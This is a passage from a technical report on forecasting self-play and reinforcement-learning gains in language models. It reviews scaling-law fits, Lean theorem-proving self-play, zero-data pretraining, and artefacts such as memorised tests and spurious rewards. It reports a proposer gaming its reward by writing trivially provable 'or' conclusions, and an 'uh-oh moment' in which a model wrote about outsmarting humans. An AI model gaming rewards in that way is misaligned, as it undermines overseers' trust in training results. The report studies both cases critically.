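The estimate of 48.5 for R-Zero's ceiling was based on two gains from a single run. A longer run can supply dozens of measurements, which is enough to fit a scaling law (a formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size). If the formula holds beyond the data used to fit it, a developer can stop a run early and still know roughly how well the model would have performed at the end.

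### Two formulas

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Researchers usually describe it with a power law:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on training, and $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term is the loss that compute can remove, where $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks. If $\alpha$ is 0.123, ten times as much compute leaves 75% of the removable loss, and halving it takes about 280 times as much compute.

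Solve rates need a different formula, because they start at some level and can't pass 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the solve rate at the start. $A$ now means the asymptote, the solve rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, so $A - R_0$ is the total possible gain. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, since the denominator is then 2. $B$ sets the steepness. With $B = 1$, the model makes 75% of the gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% by nine times, whereas with $B = 2$ it reaches 90% by three times.

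Late in a run, when $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the S-curve is almost the same as

$$R \approx A - (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B$$

This is a power law that approaches its limit from below, so the two formulas match at the end of a run but differ at the beginning. Like the formula for R-Zero's ceiling, neither can describe a collapse.

### How well early curves predicted longer runs

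Khatri and colleagues studied ordinary reinforcement learning on existing mathematics problems, not self-play. They set aside 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and continued training to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours and continued training to 45,000. The later scores closely followed both curves. The same was true in a series of smaller runs, where they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 hours and continued training to 16,000.

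These runs followed the predicted curve, although the longest one was probably easier to predict than its length suggests. It was levelling off near 0.65, so guessing that it would change little more might also have come close. Khatri and colleagues also took the test problems from the same collection as the training problems. The good predictions came from stable training methods, and some of the variants they tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours.

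The estimated asymptote depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Without the data before 5,000 hours, the power law gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases.

The asymptote also depends on the training method, not only on the model. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Training on fewer problems per step looked better early on but led to a lower asymptote, so a developer choosing a batch size after a short run would have picked the wrong one. Three repeats of the same training gave asymptotes within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

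They also left about the first 1,500 hours out of their fits. Scores rose quickly during the model's first pass through the training problems, whereas an S-curve starts slowly. That first pass took about 1,000 steps. Many of the self-play runs in earlier sections lasted only a few hundred, so they may consist mostly of the early jump that these fits exclude.

### Two curves that agree until it matters

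Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems before self-play, and someone fits two S-curves to its first million attempts. The first curve levels off at 67%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1 million attempts and $B = 1$. The second levels off at 80%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 2 million attempts and $B = 0.97$.

| Attempts | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 45.4% | 44.7% |
| 500,000 | 49.0% | 48.3% |
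| 1 million | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 2 million | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 million | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 million | 64.0% | 71.7% |

Up to a million attempts, the curves differ by less than one point, which is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same training. By 8 million, they are almost eight points apart. More frequent measurements in the first million attempts would help distinguish them only if the noise were very small. A run long enough for the curve to bend would distinguish them.

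Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, met this problem in real training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by ordinary reinforcement learning, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both runs up to step 200 with an S-curve and with a formula that has no ceiling:

$$R = R_0 + B \log(C / C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the score equals $R_0$. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, almost twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

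So nearly identical training runs of the same model led to opposite conclusions about whether a ceiling was near, and the early data did not show which conclusion would be right. Cheng and colleagues also explain why both formulas fit so well. They prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas have an error below 1% as long as the model's chance of choosing a workable strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. A close fit over that range is almost guaranteed, so it provides little evidence for either formula.

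The predictions were accurate for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning. This matters for self-play because its most interesting results concern transfer to skills the model didn't practise, and a curve fitted to the practised skill may not predict performance on others.

### Self-Guided Self-Play: a long run with a curve through it

The most thorough attempt to fit such a curve to self-play comes from Bailey and colleagues, whose 3,323 Lean problems and 7% higher limit were described earlier. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide, to the usual two and is meant to keep the proposer useful over a very long run. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which its developer had already trained to write Lean proofs.

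In each round, the proposer sees every problem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each original problem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The guide, which doesn't train during self-play, grades each new problem:

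$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance to the unsolved problem is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity score of 3 or 4 makes the whole grade 0.

The proposer's reward is this grade multiplied by $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Problems that the solver never solves get a reward of zero, as do the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose a new problem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no redundancy, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The grade is 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, before the system rescales the rewards in the batch.

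The guide's protection against bad problems relies partly on human judgment about flaws already seen in practice. The researchers ran a long trial, examined the problems it produced, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws.

Bailey and colleagues measured the share of problems solved at least once, as Dong and Ma did for STP, and fitted Khatri and colleagues' S-curve to it. They measured compute by the number of outputs the model generated. Self-play passed the asymptote of the best ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. Ordinary training left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million outputs, and self-play solved almost a tenth of those by 8 million.

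After about 200 rounds, or 6.3 million generations, the small model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts per problem. The small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, so the comparison is less impressive than the difference in size suggests. It shows that long self-play can make up for a model's much smaller size on a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model would prove new theorems more often than the large one.

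The curve's smoothness also needs careful interpretation, because a cumulative solve rate can't fall even if the solver gets worse. The solver's success rate within a single round of eight attempts also rose steadily, which is better evidence that it was still improving. Both measures use the problems the solver trained on.

### What keeps the curve rising?

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the guide lowered the fitted asymptote from 67.1% to 65.5%, a difference of about 53 problems. When the proposer didn't train, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote, and the result was worse still, though better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the proposer saw no unsolved problems and had no guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training.

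Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the proposer what the solver couldn't yet do. This fits the coding experiments, where guidance from outside examples helped more than a reward for difficulty. The result for the untrained proposer fits less well, because training the proposer for difficulty had barely changed the coding scores. The length of the run may explain this, since a fixed proposer can supply enough new problems for a short run but run out in a long one.

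The system with the guide had solved more problems at every point in training, but the clearest change in the proposer's problems came late. At around 4 million generations, the proposer without a guide began to write conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Proving any one alternative is enough to prove such a statement, even though it can look hard. The share of conclusions in this form rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. For one unsolved theorem about the sides of a triangle, the system with the guide took a useful first step by writing a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, while the system without a guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

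Once the proposer's problems began to change, the solver could train on many more problems but solved fewer of the original ones. An experiment that stopped at 3 million generations would not have shown this change.

Comparing methods early in a run could also be misleading. STP, the earlier self-play system for Lean, was ahead of Self-Guided Self-Play until about 1 million generations and behind it afterwards.

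The solver's training rule also mattered. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, which is related to GRPO, because Khatri and colleagues had found it reached a high asymptote. It was the worst of three methods on the Lean problems. The solver's proofs soon became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never, which left the proposer almost no reward to learn from. Adding self-play to CISPO left the asymptote essentially unchanged. A training rule with a high asymptote in one setting can evidently have a low one in another, at least when the second setting rewards variety.

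### How firm is the 7%?

Bailey and colleagues checked their curve by refitting it to less data. When they left out the last 30% of the run, the asymptote fell by 1.6%. Across 100 fits to random halves of the data, its standard deviation was 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. They present the asymptote as an additional measure that can't replace a long run.

The random halves mostly test for noise, since each one still covers the whole run. Dropping the last 30% is closer to a forecast, but it only extrapolates from about 5.6 million generations to 8 million. The invented curves above would have been easy to tell apart by then. The test therefore supports an asymptote fitted after the curve has started to bend, but gives little reason to trust one fitted to the first million generations.

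By the same standard, the advantage over ordinary training looks real, but the guide's advantage is less certain because its 1.6 points are about as large as the shift from dropping the late data. The fits also leave out everything before 100,000 generations, where the gains were unusually fast. Ordinary training ran for only half as long as self-play, so its asymptote is estimated from a shorter curve. The researchers used one model size, so their curve can't predict what a larger model would gain. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in larger models with Absolute Zero, but they tested only three sizes from one family, which is too few to establish a formula.

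### Learning from programs, starting from nothing

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether self-play could replace the first stage of training, when a model normally learns to predict human text. They used two models, a proposer and a solver, which both start with random parameters. The proposer writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and running them produces sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it.

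A program might start at 1, then repeatedly print the number and add 2, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, and in principle these programs can produce any sequence that a computer can. But most are useless for learning, so the proposer has to find the useful ones.

Difficulty would be a poor reward here, because random bytes are the hardest of all to predict and teach nothing. The proposer instead earns

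$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the sequence $y$ would change the solver's parameters $\theta_e$ in round $e$. The bracket on the right is the difference between those parameters and their values halfway through the run so far, and $P_e$ adjusts for each parameter's current step size. The gradient is near zero for a sequence the solver has mastered, and large but without a consistent direction for random noise. The reward is high when a sequence would push the solver further in a direction in which it has already been learning. *CompassPlay* used a similar comparison of gradients, but with solved mathematics problems as the reference instead of the solver's own history.

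The researchers then tested the solver on real data it had never trained on and fitted a power law to the loss for each kind of data.

| Data | Exponent $\alpha$ after self-play | Published exponents from training on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066 or 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Sound recordings, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Program code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
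| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Surprisingly, a power law holds for text, images and sound even though the models were trained on none of them. This suggests that some of what models learn from human data is general structure, such as copying and repetition, which they can also learn from programs.

An exponent describes only how fast the removable loss shrinks, so self-play's high exponents don't show that it is the better way to train. Self-play also leaves more loss that further self-play can't remove, because practice on programs can't teach a model which words exist in English. The exponents may also be imprecise. The two values for photographs come from the same images with the bytes in a different order, and one is more than twice the other, even though Cowsik and colleagues report that the order made no appreciable difference to how well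 the solver predicted the images.

The proposer's learning mattered, since the loss fell much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language. In 164 million random programs, they found none that printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence, while the trained proposer wrote examples of both within 512 rounds. Sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and other sound.

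The proposer also kept improving. Small new models learned more from the programs it wrote when those programs came from a longer stretch of its training, and they became better at predicting text, sound and images.

### How much real data went into "zero data"?

The solver never trained on real data, but Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rates, the batch size and one other setting for the lowest loss on web text and DNA. The power laws for those two kinds of data therefore look slightly better than they should. The researchers didn't use images or sound to choose the settings, so those provide a cleaner test.

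The way the researchers built the curves also makes them smoother. They compared every model size, every saved stage of training and groups of several models with averaged predictions, and kept a result only if it beat everything that used the same compute or less. A curve built like this can't rise, and a run that got worse after a certain point drops out of it. The power laws describe the best result achievable with hindsight at each level of compute, and a single run might be much less regular.

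All of the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest models in most of this report's other experiments. The researchers write that the most immediate question is whether the pattern continues in larger models.

One proposed explanation for the power law assumes that self-play produces useful structure at a rate that follows a power law, and that loss falls as a power of the amount of structure. Loss would then also follow a power law in compute. This explanation is consistent, but it assumes a regularity much like the one it is meant to explain.

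A practical test gave a more modest result. The researchers trained a 24-million-parameter model on real data, starting from either random parameters or those learned through self-play. On sound data, the model converged after 320 million tokens with the self-play start and 496 million with the random start. On images, it took 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and these token counts don't include the compute used for self-play.

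### When more steps stop helping

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) used self-play on one problem at a time. They trained a separate proposer and solver for each of 28 programming problems, both as add-ons to an 8-billion-parameter model. The proposer reads the target problem and writes related practice problems, each with a program that solves it. Running that program gives the right outputs, so the solver can practice without any check on the target problem.

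In one case, the target problem was to find, for each number in a list, the greatest common divisor it could share with a group of *K* numbers from the list. The proposer's first problem was to find the largest integer that divides at least *K* of the numbers, which uses most of the idea needed to solve the target.

The average share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points without any check on answers to the target problem. Most of the gain came in the first 10 of 50 training steps, after which scores stayed roughly flat. The paper plots the effect of more compute for the rival methods, but for self-play it shows only the scores over those 50 steps.

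Much of the flat stretch is probably due to a lack of room for improvement. The nine hardest problems, which the untrained model solved in at most 10% of attempts, showed almost no gain. If the 35 points are an average over all 28 problems, the other 19 must have risen from about 38% to around 90%. A smooth average curve would hide this split. More steps could add little on the 19, and there is no evidence in the results that they would help with the hardest nine.

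### Fits and forecasts

A forecast must be made before the result is known, so a curve fitted to a finished run only describes what happened. The works above differ in how close they come to forecasting.

| Work | Training | Data behind the curve | Test of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Ordinary reinforcement learning | First 50,000 GPU-hours | Run continued to 100,000 hours and followed the curve |
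| Cheng and colleagues | Ordinary reinforcement learning | First 200 steps | Runs continued to step 350, each favouring a different formula |
| Bailey and colleagues | Self-play on Lean problems | Almost the whole run | Refitted without the last 30%, asymptote 1.6% lower |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Self-play from random parameters | Best results of finished runs | Exponents compared with published ones |

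Both tests that continued a run past the fitted data used ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play may be harder to extrapolate because the proposer changes the training problems during the run. In the Lean experiment without a guide, the proposer began producing a different kind of problem at about 4 million generations, and the S-curve doesn't account for such a change.

Even the 100,000-hour prediction used the first half of the same run. To predict a run before it starts, a researcher has to use a curve from other runs, as Jones did when he used small Hex boards to predict results on larger ones. For language models, the natural choice would be runs with smaller models. Cowsik and colleagues already have curves for several model sizes, so they could publish the loss they expect from a model ten times larger, with a margin of error, before training it. For Self-Guided Self-Play, someone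 would first have to repeat the run at two or three other model sizes.

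## Which surprising results survived a second look?

Researchers have called several self-play results surprising, but a misleading test can also produce a surprise. A real surprise should meet three conditions:

- It contradicted a published expectation, or no published expectation covered it.
- The training did not reward it directly.
- It holds up after checks for misleading scores, memorised answers, weak starting scores and chance.

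A result that fails the last condition is an artefact. One that passes may still have been foreseeable from earlier work, even if nobody had predicted it in print. The researchers' own surprise is weak evidence that a result was unforeseeable, because they rarely publish a forecast first.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

An older dispute shows how a scoring rule can make a result look surprising. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that appeared only in larger language models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of score. When the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with partial credit, performance often rose smoothly with model size.

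Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is $p^{10}$.

| Steps right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The model improves steadily, but its score is still below 3% when it gets 70% of the steps right, and rises sharply after that. Someone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted the jump. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a perfect answer, so Schaeffer's argument explains why such gains are hard to foresee but doesn't show that they are unreal.

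Verifiers in self-play usually mark a whole answer as pass or fail, so the same effect can appear there. But most surprising self-play results are unexpectedly large gains, which need other checks.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. In an earlier version of the abstract, they also reported a gain of 24.1 points from training on incorrect answers.

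Random rewards have improved Qwen models in ordinary reinforcement learning, and much of the evidence for self-play also comes from Qwen models. If random rewards can produce most of a gain, a model that improves during self-play may have learned little from the tasks it set itself.

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from the same training.

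Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this limit's effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and suggested that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by accident. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

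### Had the models seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the original training data for Qwen models contained the test problems. They gave several models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
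| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question. The two newest tests came out too late for the model to have memorised them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. True rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with spurious rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

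Memorised test answers raise a model's score before training as well as after, so they exaggerate the gain only if training makes them easier to retrieve. This is a particular worry for Qwen2.5 models on older tests, even when the models trained only on problems they wrote themselves.

### Random rewards on new problems

Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two saved versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic mathematics problems. One came from the end of the main text training, and the other had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

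When both versions were trained on the same answers, written by the earlier version, the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version's best run rose from 2.5% to 9.5%. So the effect of random rewards depends on something in the model being trained.

The 80% result is not typical. The later version's average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to leave out. The average gain was larger, 13.7 points, when the later version had written the answers.

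In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from meaningless questions, so the successful runs must have brought out an ability it already had.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the experiments used different prompts, limits and models. The finding was surprising because it contradicted the usual view that useful training needs accurate rewards. Some of the effect remains on new problems, though far less reliably than the first results suggested.

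### Low starting scores

An untrained model may get no credit for a correct answer because of how the answer is formatted. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example in which the untrained and trained models both correctly chose option B. The untrained model stated its choice in a sentence, while the trained one put the letter in a box, a common format for final answers in mathematics. Some grading programs read only the box. On 500 questions from one science test, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while a program that also read the sentences measured a gain of 9.8.

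Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The trained models had practised mathematics and the tests mostly covered other subjects, so a higher score would normally count as transfer. About 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in answer format. This format effect was close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already boxed almost every answer, and almost absent in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. Lyu also used some grading programs on tests their developers don't use them for, so the 82% may not hold for published scores.

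The prompt format can also inflate apparent gains in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions came in the official chat format, which these models had not been trained to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Lyu's method can't detect this, because the untrained model's answers really are worse in the chat format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an odd prompt, without training, improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

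### Does self-play add abilities?

Even when a gain passes these checks, the model may only be producing more often answers it could already produce occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

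Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes a set of tests.

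The researchers called their result surprising, and many people in the field had expected the opposite, but Patel's sceptic predicted it in late 2023.

One of those researchers, Andrew Zhao, was also first author on *Absolute Zero*. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applied the same test to that system, using Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models trained by self-play did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models' lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may have preserved more of the original range of solutions than ordinary training does, though it did not clearly extend that range.

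Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can never produce a solution that has zero probability under the base model. Strictly speaking, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when the base model would almost never write it.

Later work suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, at least with help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts, across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems near or beyond the model's limit and gives the model guidance from a teacher, which pure self-play lacks. This result is compatible with the earlier work, which had already found that learning from a stronger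 model can add new reasoning patterns.

### Better mathematics from code and card games

Zhao and colleagues called Absolute Zero's results surprising because their models practised only on Python puzzles, yet gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. But they chose code partly because earlier experiments had shown that training on code improves reasoning, so they had reason to expect some gain in mathematics, even though they did not state that prediction.

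The size of the gain is less certain. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family and started with low scores, and the tests included AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5 had partly memorised. Two other groups replicated the gain with newer Qwen models, but found it to be much smaller. Some of the original 15 points probably came from the models recovering from a poor start.

The connection between code and mathematics may also be closer than it looks. Absolute Zero rewards a model for working out what a program does without running it. Random rewards strengthened a similar behavior in Qwen2.5-Math, and its mathematics scores rose. A gain of that kind can be explained without a general improvement in reasoning, though Absolute Zero used different Qwen models, which may not behave the same way.

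One finding about Absolute Zero's reward did not replicate. Liu, Jin and colleagues, using a different training system, found that aiming for tasks the solver gets right half the time worked better than that reward. When Chae and colleagues made a similar change in Absolute Zero itself, accuracy fell by 2%.

The gains from card games are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on Kuhn poker, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose by more than nine points. Sutskever's remark that competitive self-play is too narrow came months later, so it doesn't count as a prior expectation that this result contradicted. Cheng, Hu and colleagues had already found gains of about a point from a word game, which made a small improvement plausible but not one this large.

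Some evidence counts against the idea that the gains come only from learning how to format answers. The untrained model scored 47.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with prompts that included solved examples, so it had already been shown how to present an answer. Poker self-play raised the score to 57.7%, while imitating expert poker games raised it only to 48.8%.

The gain was much smaller in models that were already competent. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, but the rewards in that test were not random, because good play still beats such an opponent more often. A stricter check would decide the winner of each poker game by tossing a coin. Until someone runs that check, the large gain in untuned models is a good but unconfirmed candidate for an unforeseen result.

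### A small prover against a large one

Bailey and colleagues' small prover solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times its size, but it made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, while the larger model made four. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it will find a proof about 0.4% of the time with four attempts and about 80% of the time with 1,600.

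The result is therefore misleading as a comparison of the two models' ability. It is sound evidence that a long search combined with training can make up for size, though this is not very surprising, since Sutskever had described self-play in 2018 as a way to turn compute into data. Giving the large model 1,600 attempts, or testing both models on theorems that neither had seen, would show how much of the small model's lead came from what it had learned.

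### Learning from examples without natural data

Cowsik and colleagues trained their models on the output of generated programs, with no text, images or sound. The models could still learn unfamiliar tasks from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. For example, a model with this ability can see 3 → 6, 5 → 10 and 8 → 16, then complete 11 → with 22.

This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the training requires much the same skill as learning from examples. Each training sequence comes from a program that the solver can't see, so the solver has to work out the pattern from the earlier bytes to predict the later ones.

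Cowsik and colleagues also set out to test whether patterns such as copying and recursion would carry over to natural data, and they cited earlier work suggesting they could. They used real text and DNA only to choose training settings, which is unlikely to explain the new ability, so the result appears real. But it largely confirmed their hypothesis, so it was not much of a surprise.

### The better-informed proposer

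Pu and colleagues call their Grounded Proposer Paradox counter-intuitive. When the tasks were unfiltered and the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed sooner if the proposer knew the true answers. Most people would expect better information to help, and training did not explicitly reward a faster collapse, so the claim meets the first two conditions.

The paradox doesn't yet meet the third criterion, because it rests on two Python runs, neither of them repeated, and the runs in the artificial language did not clearly support it. In Mao and colleagues' 16 runs, repeats of the same training ended up far apart, so the difference between the two Python runs may be chance. The paradox could be real, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

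Pu and colleagues' main finding holds up better. All six runs with a strict filter remained stable, across three combinations of rewards and two languages. This was unexpected because many researchers had treated collapse mainly as a problem of reward design. The result held when the researchers changed the task, but all the runs used one 4-billion-parameter model, so it still needs testing on other models.

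### What can one alarming transcript show?

Zhao and colleagues also reported that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying statements in its reasoning while being trained with Absolute Zero, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In the example they printed, the model was inventing a puzzle and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

The reward explains part of this. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so training encourages it to write puzzling programs. The reward does not depend on the remark about humans, which may echo science fiction or online boasting in the model's original training text. The transcript shows that such a statement can occur during self-play, but not that self-play made it more likely or that the model would act on it.

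To test whether self-play training makes worrying statements more common, researchers could give the same puzzle-writing prompt to the model before and after training, and have readers mark such statements without knowing which version wrote them. If 300 transcripts from the untrained model contained none, the true rate would probably be below 1%. A clearly higher rate after training, repeated in several runs and absent when the proposer's reward was random, would be evidence of a general effect. The "uh-oh moment" is a reason to run this test, but it doesn't establish an effect of self-play, because "occasionally" doesn't give a rate for either version.
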